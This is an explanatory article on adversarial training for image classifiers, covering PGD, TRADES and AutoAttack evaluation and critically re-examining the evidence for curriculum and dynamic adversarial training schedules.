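# Curriculum, dynamic and friendly adversarial training: weakening the training attack early in training or at the decision boundary

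## Adversarial training and the strength of the training attack

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier resist small, malicious changes to its inputs. The developer attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it the correct answer on the attacked inputs. It is the most studied and benchmarked defence of its kind, but training takes several times as long, and the finished classifier usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Between 2018 and 2020, three research groups proposed weakening the training attack, arguing that using full strength throughout training does harm. Their methods are curriculum adversarial training (CAT), dynamic adversarial training (DAT) and friendly adversarial training (FAT).

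### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a network can do well on new images and still fail on altered copies that look the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the networks' largely linear behaviour. In a linear model, thousands of tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output if they all push it in the same direction. They also trained a network on adversarial examples, and its test error on handwritten digits fell.

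Most papers in this literature limit how much the attacker may change each coordinate of the input, and call this limit the perturbation budget, ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change all of them at once by up to 8 in either direction. The allowed inputs therefore fill a box around the original image.

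Clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that it still labels correctly when a specified attack modifies them within the budget.

### The min-max objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula:

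$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, D is the distribution of such pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over D. The network's weights are θ, and the perturbation is δ. The loss L is normally the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The inner maximization, in brackets, searches for the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

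Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the box. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and the step size is α. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each colour value, and the sign function keeps only the direction. The projection Π clips any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. A single step of size ε gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is older and takes less compute.

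Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD can stand in for the true maximum of the loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The local maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. This is evidence about what gradient-following can find, and they noted that it does not rule out isolated higher maxima.

With their CIFAR-10 settings (seven attack steps of size 2, ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale), a training step starts by drawing a batch of images and shifting each to a random point inside its box. In each attack step, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, without changing the weights. If a red value was 120 in the original image and 123 after the random shift, and the loss keeps rising with it, the value moves to 125, 127 and then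 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, where it stays. After seven attack steps, the program computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels and updates the weights to lower it. The next batch needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed.

### What a strong training attack costs

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so training with a seven-step attack takes eight pairs of passes per batch instead of one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say that adversarial training usually takes more than ten times as long as normal training. On recent hardware, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same mid-sized network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) in about 6,950 seconds with multi-step PGD and about 2,000 seconds with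 single-step FGSM.

The obvious way to reduce computation is to use the one-step attack throughout training, but this often fails badly. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM with a large perturbation budget learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Later work gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a sudden version of this failure, in which robust accuracy collapses to near zero in the middle of training while clean accuracy stays high. Refined one-step methods can fail too. *SORA* (2026) reports one that reached 74.86% clean accuracy but 1.90% robust accuracy on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. Any scheme that weakens the training attack has to avoid this failure.

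Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' wide network labelled 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The gap has not closed since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average. More than half of those comparisons use only a similar architecture, but the average gap among exact matches is 7.9 points.

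Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy example in which robustness conflicts with accuracy on clean data. They divide a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels, 0 and 1. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no error on clean points, but its robust error is 100% because an attack of size ε can push any point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always outputs 1 is wrong on half the points, but an attack can't increase its error because its output doesn't depend on the input. Classes of real images, such as cats and trucks, are hardly interleaved this finely, so the example proves that a conflict is possible but doesn't show how large it is on real data.

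Mądry and colleagues gave a more practical reason. A boundary that separates whole boxes has to be more intricate than one that separates single points, and a network may lack the capacity for it. When trained against PGD, their smallest networks predicted the same class for every input.

Neither argument establishes that a weaker attack will restore clean accuracy. In Pan and Yao's comparison, the FGSM-trained network had a clean accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 85.4% for the PGD-trained network. Part of that difference may come from their selection rule, which kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out data. Because FGSM training is prone to collapse, this rule can select a checkpoint from early in training.

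### TRADES: a dial between the two accuracies

Zhang and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method, TRADES, that makes the exchange explicit. They split robust error into two parts: the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. The training objective has one term for each:

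$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

In this formula, f(x) is the network's output on the clean image and f(x′) is its output on the attacked one. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was right, and so pushes the boundary away from the data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains that in practice the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets the strength of the penalty. PGD again does the inner search, but it starts from the clean image with a little random noise added, because at the clean image itself the two outputs are identical and the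 gradient is zero.

Raising β increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. A new method that gains clean accuracy and loses some robust accuracy may therefore be no better than lowering β. To count as progress, it has to reach a pair of accuracies that no setting of β reaches.

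### Curriculum learning and three measures of strength

Mądry and colleagues trained a large network against the strongest adversary available from start to finish. The case for using a weaker attack draws on curriculum learning, which *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) defines as training on easier data first and harder data later. The survey divides any such method into a difficulty measurer, which ranks the data, and a training scheduler, which determines when the harder data is introduced.

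*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) dates the formal definition of curriculum learning to 2009, but reports that researchers in the 1990s had already experimented with withholding examples or enlarging the network as training went on, with differing results. The evidence for image classifiers is favourable but limited. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (2018) used other, already trained networks to rank images by difficulty. Showing the easy images first sped up early learning in every case, while final accuracy improved on the more difficult tasks.

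CAT, DAT and FAT leave the original photographs as they are and vary difficulty through the attack, rather than by ranking images. All three schemes address whether every training example needs a full-strength attack from the first epoch, and each needs its own difficulty measurer to answer that question.

- Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, measure strength by the number of PGD steps.
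- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure it by how nearly the attack has converged, using a score that falls to zero when following the gradient can achieve nothing more within the budget.
- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, measure it by whether the network already misclassifies the example, and stop the attack at that point or a few steps later.

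### Measuring robust accuracy

An attack's failure to find a harmful perturbation is little evidence that none exists, since a better search might have found one. Every robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper estimate, and a weak test attack makes a model look more robust than it is. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

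PGD-20 became the customary test, often beside a variant that swaps the cross-entropy for the Carlini–Wagner loss. Write z for the network's raw scores, one per class, before it converts them to probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

This is the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. The swap matters because when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions.

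Such failures are called gradient masking, where the model gives an attacker no useful gradients although adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven depended on gradient masking. It broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the other two, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack. The paper also lists warning signs of masking, including a one-step attack that outperforms an iterative one, and an attack without access to the model's gradients that outperforms one with full access.

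Hand-tuning an attack for each new defence is slow and easy to get wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore assembled AutoAttack, four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
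- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss divides the gap between two class scores by the spread of the scores, so multiplying them by a constant changes nothing.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

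An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. This variety helps when testing models that mask gradients. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests had 81.3% clean accuracy and kept 79.7% under APGD-CE, but only 40.2% under the full ensemble. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench adopted it for its rankings, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard lists each model's best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack result. Papers still report older attacks too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and Carlini–Wagner as well as AutoAttack, which it describes as widely considered the most reliable.

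The choice of test attack can change which training method ranks higher. In Pan and Yao's experiments, a one-step method called LIET scored 56.1% under PGD-20, while PGD training with weight averaging (a smoothing of the network's weights over time) scored 54.3%. Under AutoAttack the order reversed, with LIET at 50.0% and PGD training with weight averaging at 50.5%. Both gaps exceed the variation between repeated runs, so a lead of one or two percentage points under PGD-20 is weak evidence that one training method is more robust than another.

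## Measuring strength by the number of attack steps: curriculum adversarial training

Plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 attacks every image with seven PGD steps from the first epoch to the last. Cai and colleagues suspected this was too hard a start. When they trained a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network) this way, its accuracy under attack kept rising on the training images, but on the test images it peaked at around 45% and then fell, a pattern later researchers named robust overfitting. They concluded that the network was fitting the particular attack it trained against. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) begins with no attack and adds one step each time the network stops improving.

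### The attack and the lessons

CAT needs a family of attacks that runs from weak to strong in small increments. Cai and colleagues used a version of PGD that they write PGD(k):

$$x^{i+1} = \Omega\Big(x^{i} + \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{i}, y)\big)\Big), \qquad x^{0} = x$$

Here k is the number of steps, and Ω only keeps colour values within their valid range. The attack starts from the original image, whereas Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the box. Its step size shrinks as k grows, so k steps in a constant direction end exactly at the edge of the budget. A higher k therefore makes the attack recompute its direction more often without letting it travel further. PGD(0) leaves the image unchanged, and PGD(1) is FGSM.

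Training runs through lessons l = 0, 1, …, K, where K is the largest number of steps the developer wants to train against:

1. Train for one epoch, attacking every training image with PGD(l). In lesson 0 these are ordinary images.
2. Attack a held-out validation set with PGD(0), PGD(1) and so on up to PGD(l), and count the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every one of these attacks.
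3. If this share has not risen for 10 epochs, restore the weights from the best epoch and move on to lesson l + 1. Otherwise repeat the lesson.
4. Stop after lesson K.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 use K = 7 and ε = 8/255. Those on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers, use K = 10 and ε = 12/255.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed friendly adversarial training, later objected that a developer needs domain knowledge to decide when CAT should raise the step count. This objection is only partly fair, because the 10-epoch rule automates the decision, though the developer still has to choose the 10 epochs and the value of K.

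Cai and colleagues report that the curriculum shortens training significantly. Early lessons require less computation, and if all eight CIFAR-10 lessons lasted equally long, a training batch would need 4.5 forward and backward passes on average, against eight for plain seven-step training. But each change of lesson discards the last 10 epochs, or at least 70 epochs in a full run, and the validation attacks require extra computation. Other work also supports starting without an attack. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) found that the initial phase of adversarial training is redundant and that ordinary training can replace it.

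### Forgetting and batch mixing

The curriculum alone did not make networks more robust, and Cai and colleagues partly attributed this to forgetting. After lesson 7, a ResNet-50 trained on SVHN had almost 100% accuracy under PGD(6) and PGD(7), but by lesson 9 its accuracy under PGD(6) had dropped below 10%.

Their remedy, batch mixing, keeps the old attacks in the training data. In lesson l, the program divides each batch equally among PGD(0), PGD(1) and so on up to PGD(l). With their batch size of 200, a batch in lesson 7 contains 25 unmodified images and 25 images at each strength from one step to seven. Mixing raised the ResNet-50's accuracy against all attacks of up to K steps, the measure that the curriculum itself uses, from 67.48% to 73.36% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.72% to 79.02% on SVHN.

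A network that resists a nine-step attack but fails against a six-step one has probably not learned to resist small changes in general, so "forgetting" may overstate what it had learned. Without a random start, PGD(k) shifts each colour value by one of only k + 1 amounts, unless a gradient is zero or a value is clipped. With the SVHN budget, PGD(6) produces shifts of 0, ±4, ±8 and ±12, while PGD(9) produces ±1.3, ±4, ±6.7, ±9.3 and ±12. A network could learn to recognise such a pattern, as networks trained only against FGSM can. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results from attacking networks with more steps than they had used in training.

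### Rounding the inputs to 4 bits

Networks trained with the curriculum and batch mixing withstood attacks of up to K steps but collapsed under longer ones. Raising K does not solve this, since an attacker can always take more steps. Cai and colleagues instead added quantization, which rounds every colour value in a test image to one of 16 levels (4 bits) before the image enters the network. They acknowledge that other researchers had easily broken quantization as a defence on its own, but argue that it works differently after a curriculum. Rounding leaves only a finite number of distinct inputs near each image, so a long attack will often produce the same input as a short one, and the network has already trained on the results of short attacks.

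This is less convincing than it sounds, because a change within the CIFAR-10 budget of 8 can still move most values to a different level. Sixteen evenly spaced levels between 0 and 255 lie 17 apart, about twice the budget. (The notation of Cai and colleagues implies a spacing of about 16, which changes little.) A red value of 120, for example, rounds to 119. If the attacker raises it to 125, it still rounds to 119, and the perturbation disappears. If the attacker raises it to 128, it rounds to 136, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 17. Only the 16 values that already sit exactly on a level are out of the attacker's reach, since a change of 8 can carry any of the other 240 across a rounding threshold.

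A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who can choose between two levels for most of them can produce well over 2²⁰⁰⁰ different rounded images. No training run could cover more than a negligible fraction of them. With the SVHN budget of 12, the attacker can change every value to another level.

### The claimed gain

Cai and colleagues measured what they call empirical worst-case accuracy, a demanding test for 2018. A test image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in a set. The set contains PGD(k) with 1 to 10 steps and with 20, 50 and 100 steps, an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner, and black-box attacks, which craft adversarial examples on a substitute network and transfer them to the target.

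With DenseNet-161, a 161-layer network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.18% with plain adversarial training to 69.27% with the full method, a gain of 23 percentage points that the paper reports as 25%. On SVHN, the paper reports a 35% gain, from 40.38% to 75.66%, but the first figure comes from DenseNet-161 and the second from ResNet-50. With DenseNet-161 for both, SVHN accuracy rose from 40.38% to 74.58%.

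The ResNet-50 baseline on SVHN is not a useful comparison. Its training accuracy hardly improved for a long time, and it scored exactly 19.59% with rounding, without rounding, and when tested only against attacks of up to 10 steps. A network that gives every image the same label would produce identical scores like these.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.49% for the ResNet-50 and 90.36% for the DenseNet-161, compared with 94.31% and 95.70% after ordinary training. On SVHN it fell by at most 1.5 points. Cai and colleagues credit the unmodified images in lesson 0 and in the mixed batches with keeping these losses small. They don't report clean accuracy for plain adversarial training on the same networks, so we can't tell from their results whether the curriculum recovered any of the clean accuracy lost when training with a full-strength attack.

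### What the curriculum contributed

Cai and colleagues also tested the curriculum, mixing and quantization in every combination. Each cell in the table gives the worst-case accuracy in per cent, first without quantization and then with it. The second number in the bottom row is for the full CAT method.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | SVHN, ResNet-50 | SVHN, DenseNet-161 |
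|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.39 → 46.27 | 46.18 → 47.04 | 19.59 → 19.59 | 40.38 → 61.86 |
| Curriculum only | 41.09 → 62.78 | 41.40 → 61.25 | 0.00 → 62.39 | 0.01 → 67.79 |
| Mixing only | 38.69 → 39.90 | 33.82 → 35.33 | 32.65 → 72.67 | 29.03 → 41.88 |
| Curriculum and mixing | 2.85 → 65.93 | 1.20 → 69.27 | 0.43 → 75.66 | 0.25 → 74.58 |

Without quantization, the curriculum never beats plain adversarial training, with or without mixing, on either dataset or either network. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 scores about four points lower with the curriculum than with plain adversarial training. Adding mixing lowers the score to 2.85%, although it was supposed to help. The same network scored 73.36% against attacks of up to seven steps, so almost all of its apparent robustness disappeared once the test included longer and different attacks. In the same comparison, plain adversarial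 training fell only from 45.78% to 45.39%.

How Cai and colleagues chose checkpoints may explain some of this. On SVHN, they trained a DenseNet-161 with plain adversarial training and reached 88% accuracy under PGD(10), but only 9% under PGD(50) and 5% under PGD(100). They therefore used an earlier checkpoint for the baseline, the one with the best worst-case accuracy on validation data. The curriculum's rule for restoring weights uses only attacks up to the current lesson, so it can't detect this kind of collapse.

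Even so, the contrast between mixing with and without the curriculum is hard to explain away. Both networks finish by training on the same blend of attacks, from zero to seven steps. The one trained on this blend from the first epoch kept 38.69%, and the one moved to it gradually kept 2.85%. In this experiment, starting with weaker attacks seems to have produced a network that resists only short attacks. The reason is unclear, and Shi and Liu, in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*, describe the theoretical understanding of the strategy as limited.

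With quantization, CAT's curriculum beats plain training by 14 to 17 points on CIFAR-10, even without mixing. Cai and colleagues conclude that the curriculum is useful but works better in combination with the other two techniques. They also cite a graph in which CAT's test accuracy under attack rises above 60% while that of plain training declines. But none of their CIFAR-10 networks exceeded 47% without quantization, so the rising curve must come from a network with quantization, and the graph can't show that the curriculum cures overfitting. The whole case for CAT depends on whether the figures with quantization are real.

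### How the attacks handled rounding

On CIFAR-10, quantization adds less than one point of accuracy under attack to a ResNet-50 trained normally, and 63 points to one trained with the curriculum and mixing. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between long and short attacks. The other possibility is that the rounding in quantization stopped the attacks from working. Both explanations fit these results, so telling them apart requires knowing how the attacks computed their gradients.

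Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero between thresholds. An attacker who differentiates through it gets a gradient of zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard workaround, which Athalye and colleagues had introduced. The attacker feeds the rounded image through the network as usual, but replaces the rounding function with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

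Cai and colleagues don't say in their paper which gradients they used, and the instructions for their published code only name the training and testing scripts. The attack had some effect, because the ResNet-50 with the full method fell from 88.49% accuracy on clean images to 65.93% under attack. Cai and colleagues may have attacked the network without its rounding step and rounded the finished image afterwards. That would be a real attack, but it wouldn't account for the defence it was supposed to test, and rounding would erase many of its smaller changes.

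Chen and colleagues attacked rounded inputs with the smooth approximation, which makes their result a useful comparison. They rounded the inputs to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 16 levels and ran 40 attack steps within the usual budget. Rounding raised robust accuracy from 45.50% to 47.11%. This increase is close to the small gain that Cai and colleagues saw for plain adversarial training.

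From these and other experiments, Chen and colleagues concluded that rounding is unlikely to protect a network that has little robustness of its own, except on very simple data. One exception was MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so small changes rarely affect how they are rounded, which isn't true of CIFAR-10 photographs. A network that goes from 2.85% to 65.93% by rounding its inputs would be a remarkable counterexample, although Chen and colleagues did not test networks trained with a curriculum.

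Such a gain can come from gradient masking, as it did in another defence based on quantization. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reproduced a method that had seemed to improve robustness greatly by rounding a network's internal activations to 2 bits during adversarial training. The network was more accurate under direct attack than under transferred attacks, which is a symptom of gradient masking. Replacing the function that limits the activations removed both this symptom and the gain.

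Cai and colleagues knew about this symptom. They discounted a rival SVHN defence because its accuracy was 94.77% under direct attack but 48.67% under transferred attacks, and they included transferred attacks in their own worst-case measure for the same reason. But they report only the combined figure for the full CAT method, so readers can't check it for the same symptom.

Transferred attacks can also be too weak to expose a problem. When Wang and colleagues trained a small network with a step-count curriculum, a 20-step attack transferred from a ResNet-50 lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 72.40% to 71.13%, while a direct 20-step attack lowered it to 40.12%.

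The most direct evidence comes from *SAT* (Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, 2020), which compared several curriculum methods under AutoAttack. It left out CAT, partly because CAT's non-differentiable component complicates testing, and reported in a footnote that CAT suffered from gradient obfuscation, another term for gradient masking. (The "CAT" in its tables is customized adversarial training, an unrelated method.) The paper gives no figures for this finding, so it doesn't show how much robustness remained. Gradient masking is the more likely explanation of the 69.27%, but a published attack through the rounding step, with numbers, would be much better evidence.

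### The 2019 re-test

Wang and colleagues compared dynamic adversarial training with CAT as a baseline. They tested CAT on a WideResNet, a network with many more channels per layer than a standard ResNet, and on a small 8-layer network. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The Carlini–Wagner column shows accuracy under an attack that takes 30 PGD steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
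|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, plain | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet, curriculum | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| 8-layer network, plain | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| 8-layer network, curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 40.12 | 35.77 |

The curriculum makes no real difference under PGD-20 on either network. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy with the curriculum is slightly lower on the small network and 4.5 points lower on the WideResNet. Clean accuracy is six points higher with the curriculum on the small network but almost 10 points lower on the WideResNet. The figures for the WideResNet trained without the curriculum match those Mądry and colleagues had published for their own, so part of the difference on that network may come from other details of training.

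The small network better supports the hope behind all three schemes, since it gained clean accuracy and lost almost no robust accuracy. But it has only 8 layers and 66% clean accuracy, so it poorly represents the networks that people want to make robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that limited capacity held back robustness in this experiment.

This baseline probably did not include quantization. Wang and colleagues describe it only as training with a gradually increasing number of PGD steps, and they mention neither quantization nor batch mixing. Some doubt remains because they say they took the remaining settings from the original papers. But the results look like those of the schedule alone, since quantization raised all of Cai and colleagues' curriculum-trained CIFAR-10 networks above 60%.

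If Wang and colleagues dropped quantization, they showed that the step schedule alone gives no more robustness than plain training. If they kept it, the large gain disappeared when another group ran the attacks.

Their version of the schedule avoided the collapse to 2.85%. They report using a random starting point and a fixed step size of ε/4 for all their adversarially trained networks. A random start would stop a network from memorising a small set of possible shifts, which may be why the curriculum was harmless under PGD-20 in their experiments but led to the collapse in the original ones when combined with mixing. Neither group varied the starting point on its own, so this is a guess.

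### Whether more steps make a stronger attack

Cai and colleagues define an attack's strength as how close it comes to the true maximum of the loss within the budget. They assume that PGD(k) comes closer as k grows. This is generally true. For example, the accuracy of their own SVHN network fell from 88% under 10 steps to 5% under 100.

Wang and colleagues objected that additional steps can overshoot the maximum and end at a worse point, because PGD(k) returns its last point, not its best one. Suppose an attacker changes only one colour value, with a budget of 8, and the loss is highest when the value rises by exactly 3. PGD(3) moves in steps of 2.7, so it goes to 2.7, overshoots to 5.3 and returns to 2.7, which is 0.3 from the maximum. PGD(4) moves in steps of 2, so it goes to 2, 4, 2 and finally 4, which is 1 from the maximum.

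In this simple case, though, the attack ends at most one step from the peak, a distance of ε/k, which shrinks as k grows. Overshooting can therefore put neighbouring lessons in the wrong order of strength, but it gives no reason to expect PGD(100) to be weaker than PGD(7). The objection is stronger when the step size is fixed, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, because the attack keeps jumping back and forth over the peak however long it runs.

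Their measurements also suggest that the number of steps is a poor measure of the strength of training. With a step size of ε/6, training against 40-step attacks instead of 10-step ones made the network little or no more robust. Twelve steps of that size are enough to cross the entire box, so most of the extra steps added little. When they kept the number of steps at 20 and changed the step size, robustness varied and was highest at ε/2 or ε/4.

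Another problem with measuring an attack's strength by its number of steps, k, is that how hard the attack is to resist also depends on what the network has recently trained on. In the forgetting experiment, PGD(6) defeated a network that was in the middle of training against PGD(9), which could not happen if attacks with more steps were always at least as hard to resist as those with fewer.

Step count also ignores differences between images. CAT uses the same number of steps for every image in a lesson, although an image close to the decision boundary may be misclassified after one step and another may still be classified correctly after all seven. Wang and colleagues found that examples from the same lesson varied widely in how close the attack had come to converging. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to write all curriculum schemes as one formula, in which the attack maximizes the loss while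 keeping a difficulty score of the perturbed image below a limit that rises during training. They could not express CAT in this form because the number of steps can't be computed from the perturbed image.

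## Measuring strength by convergence: dynamic adversarial training

Wang and colleagues replaced the step count with a score, computed from the attacked image, that estimates how much more the loss could rise within the budget. Their method, dynamic adversarial training (DAT), stops attacking an image once its score drops below a threshold. The threshold falls during training, so later attacks must come closer to convergence.

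### The first-order stationary condition

Wang and colleagues call the score the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) and modelled it on the Frank–Wolfe gap, a measure of progress in constrained optimization. Write x⁰ for the original image, xᵏ for the image after k attack steps, g for the gradient of the loss at xᵏ, and 𝒳 for the box of allowed images. Then

$$c(x^k) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \langle x - x^k,\; g \rangle$$

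The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Here the two lists are the gradient and a possible move from xᵏ to an allowed image x. The result is the rise in loss that the move would produce if the gradient stayed constant along the way. FOSC is the largest such rise. It is never negative, because staying at xᵏ is allowed and gives zero.

To find the maximum, split the move into two parts measured from the original image:

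$$c(x^k) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \langle x - x^0,\; g \rangle - \langle x^k - x^0,\; g \rangle$$

Only the first term depends on x. Each entry of x − x⁰ can take any value from −ε to ε, and its product with the matching gradient entry gᵢ is largest at the end of that range with the same sign as gᵢ, where it equals ε|gᵢ|. Adding these up gives ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its absolute values:

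$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; g \rangle$$

The first term is the total increase in loss available from the centre of the box, and the second is the part of that increase that the current perturbation already produces.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is ε = 0.1 and the gradient is (3, −1) everywhere in the box. The first term is 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4, so the unmodified image scores 0.4. The perturbation (0.1, 0) subtracts 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and scores 0.1, which is the amount the attacker could still gain by lowering the second pixel. The corner (0.1, −0.1) subtracts the full 0.4 and scores 0.

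A score of zero means that no small change within the box would raise the loss to first order. If the loss were concave, shaped like a single dome over the box, FOSC would also be an upper bound on how far the attack's loss fell below the maximum in the box. A deep network's loss has many peaks, so an attack can score zero at a low one.

The score takes little computation because the attack uses the same gradient for its next step. Other papers have reused it, including *DAC-LoRA* (2025), which schedules attacks by FOSC while fine-tuning a pretrained model.

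### Low scores without a successful attack

FOSC also approaches zero when the gradient is tiny, even if the attack has made no progress. Suppose the network is very confident about the two-pixel image and the gradient is (0.003, −0.001). The unmodified image then scores 0.0004, far below the 0.1 of the half-finished attack above. A local minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, also scores zero.

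The score also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies every FOSC value by 10 without changing the path PGD follows. A fixed threshold can therefore require different numbers of PGD steps for different networks, or for the same network at different epochs.

DAT starts with a threshold of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an unmodified image scores 0.5 when the absolute values of its 3,072 gradient entries sum to about 16, an average of 0.005 each. Any image with a smaller sum meets the threshold before the attack begins, and images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence tend to have small gradients.

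Weakening the attack on images that the network already classifies correctly may reduce robustness. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trained a small network with ten-step PGD, then selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without any attack and an equal number that it classified correctly. They retrained the network using FGSM on one of the two groups and PGD on all other images. Using FGSM on the misclassified images barely affected final robustness, but using it on the correctly classified ones reduced it. DAT could lose less robustness because it eventually strengthens its attack on every image, whereas this experiment used the weaker attack throughout training.

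### The threshold schedule and the stopping rule

In epoch t, the threshold is

$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - \frac{t\, c_{\max}}{T'},\; 0\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained for 120 epochs with a starting threshold c_max of 0.5 and T′ set to 100. The threshold is therefore 0.25 at epoch 50, 0.05 at epoch 90 and zero from epoch 100. On MNIST it reaches zero at epoch 40 of 50. They suggest estimating c_max from the average FOSC of a batch of FGSM examples.

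For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Shift every image to a random starting point in its box.
2. Take one PGD step of size ε/4 on each image still under attack, and clip the result to the budget.
3. Compute each image's FOSC, and stop attacking those whose score has fallen below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has stopped on every image or has taken ten steps.
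5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images, with their original labels.

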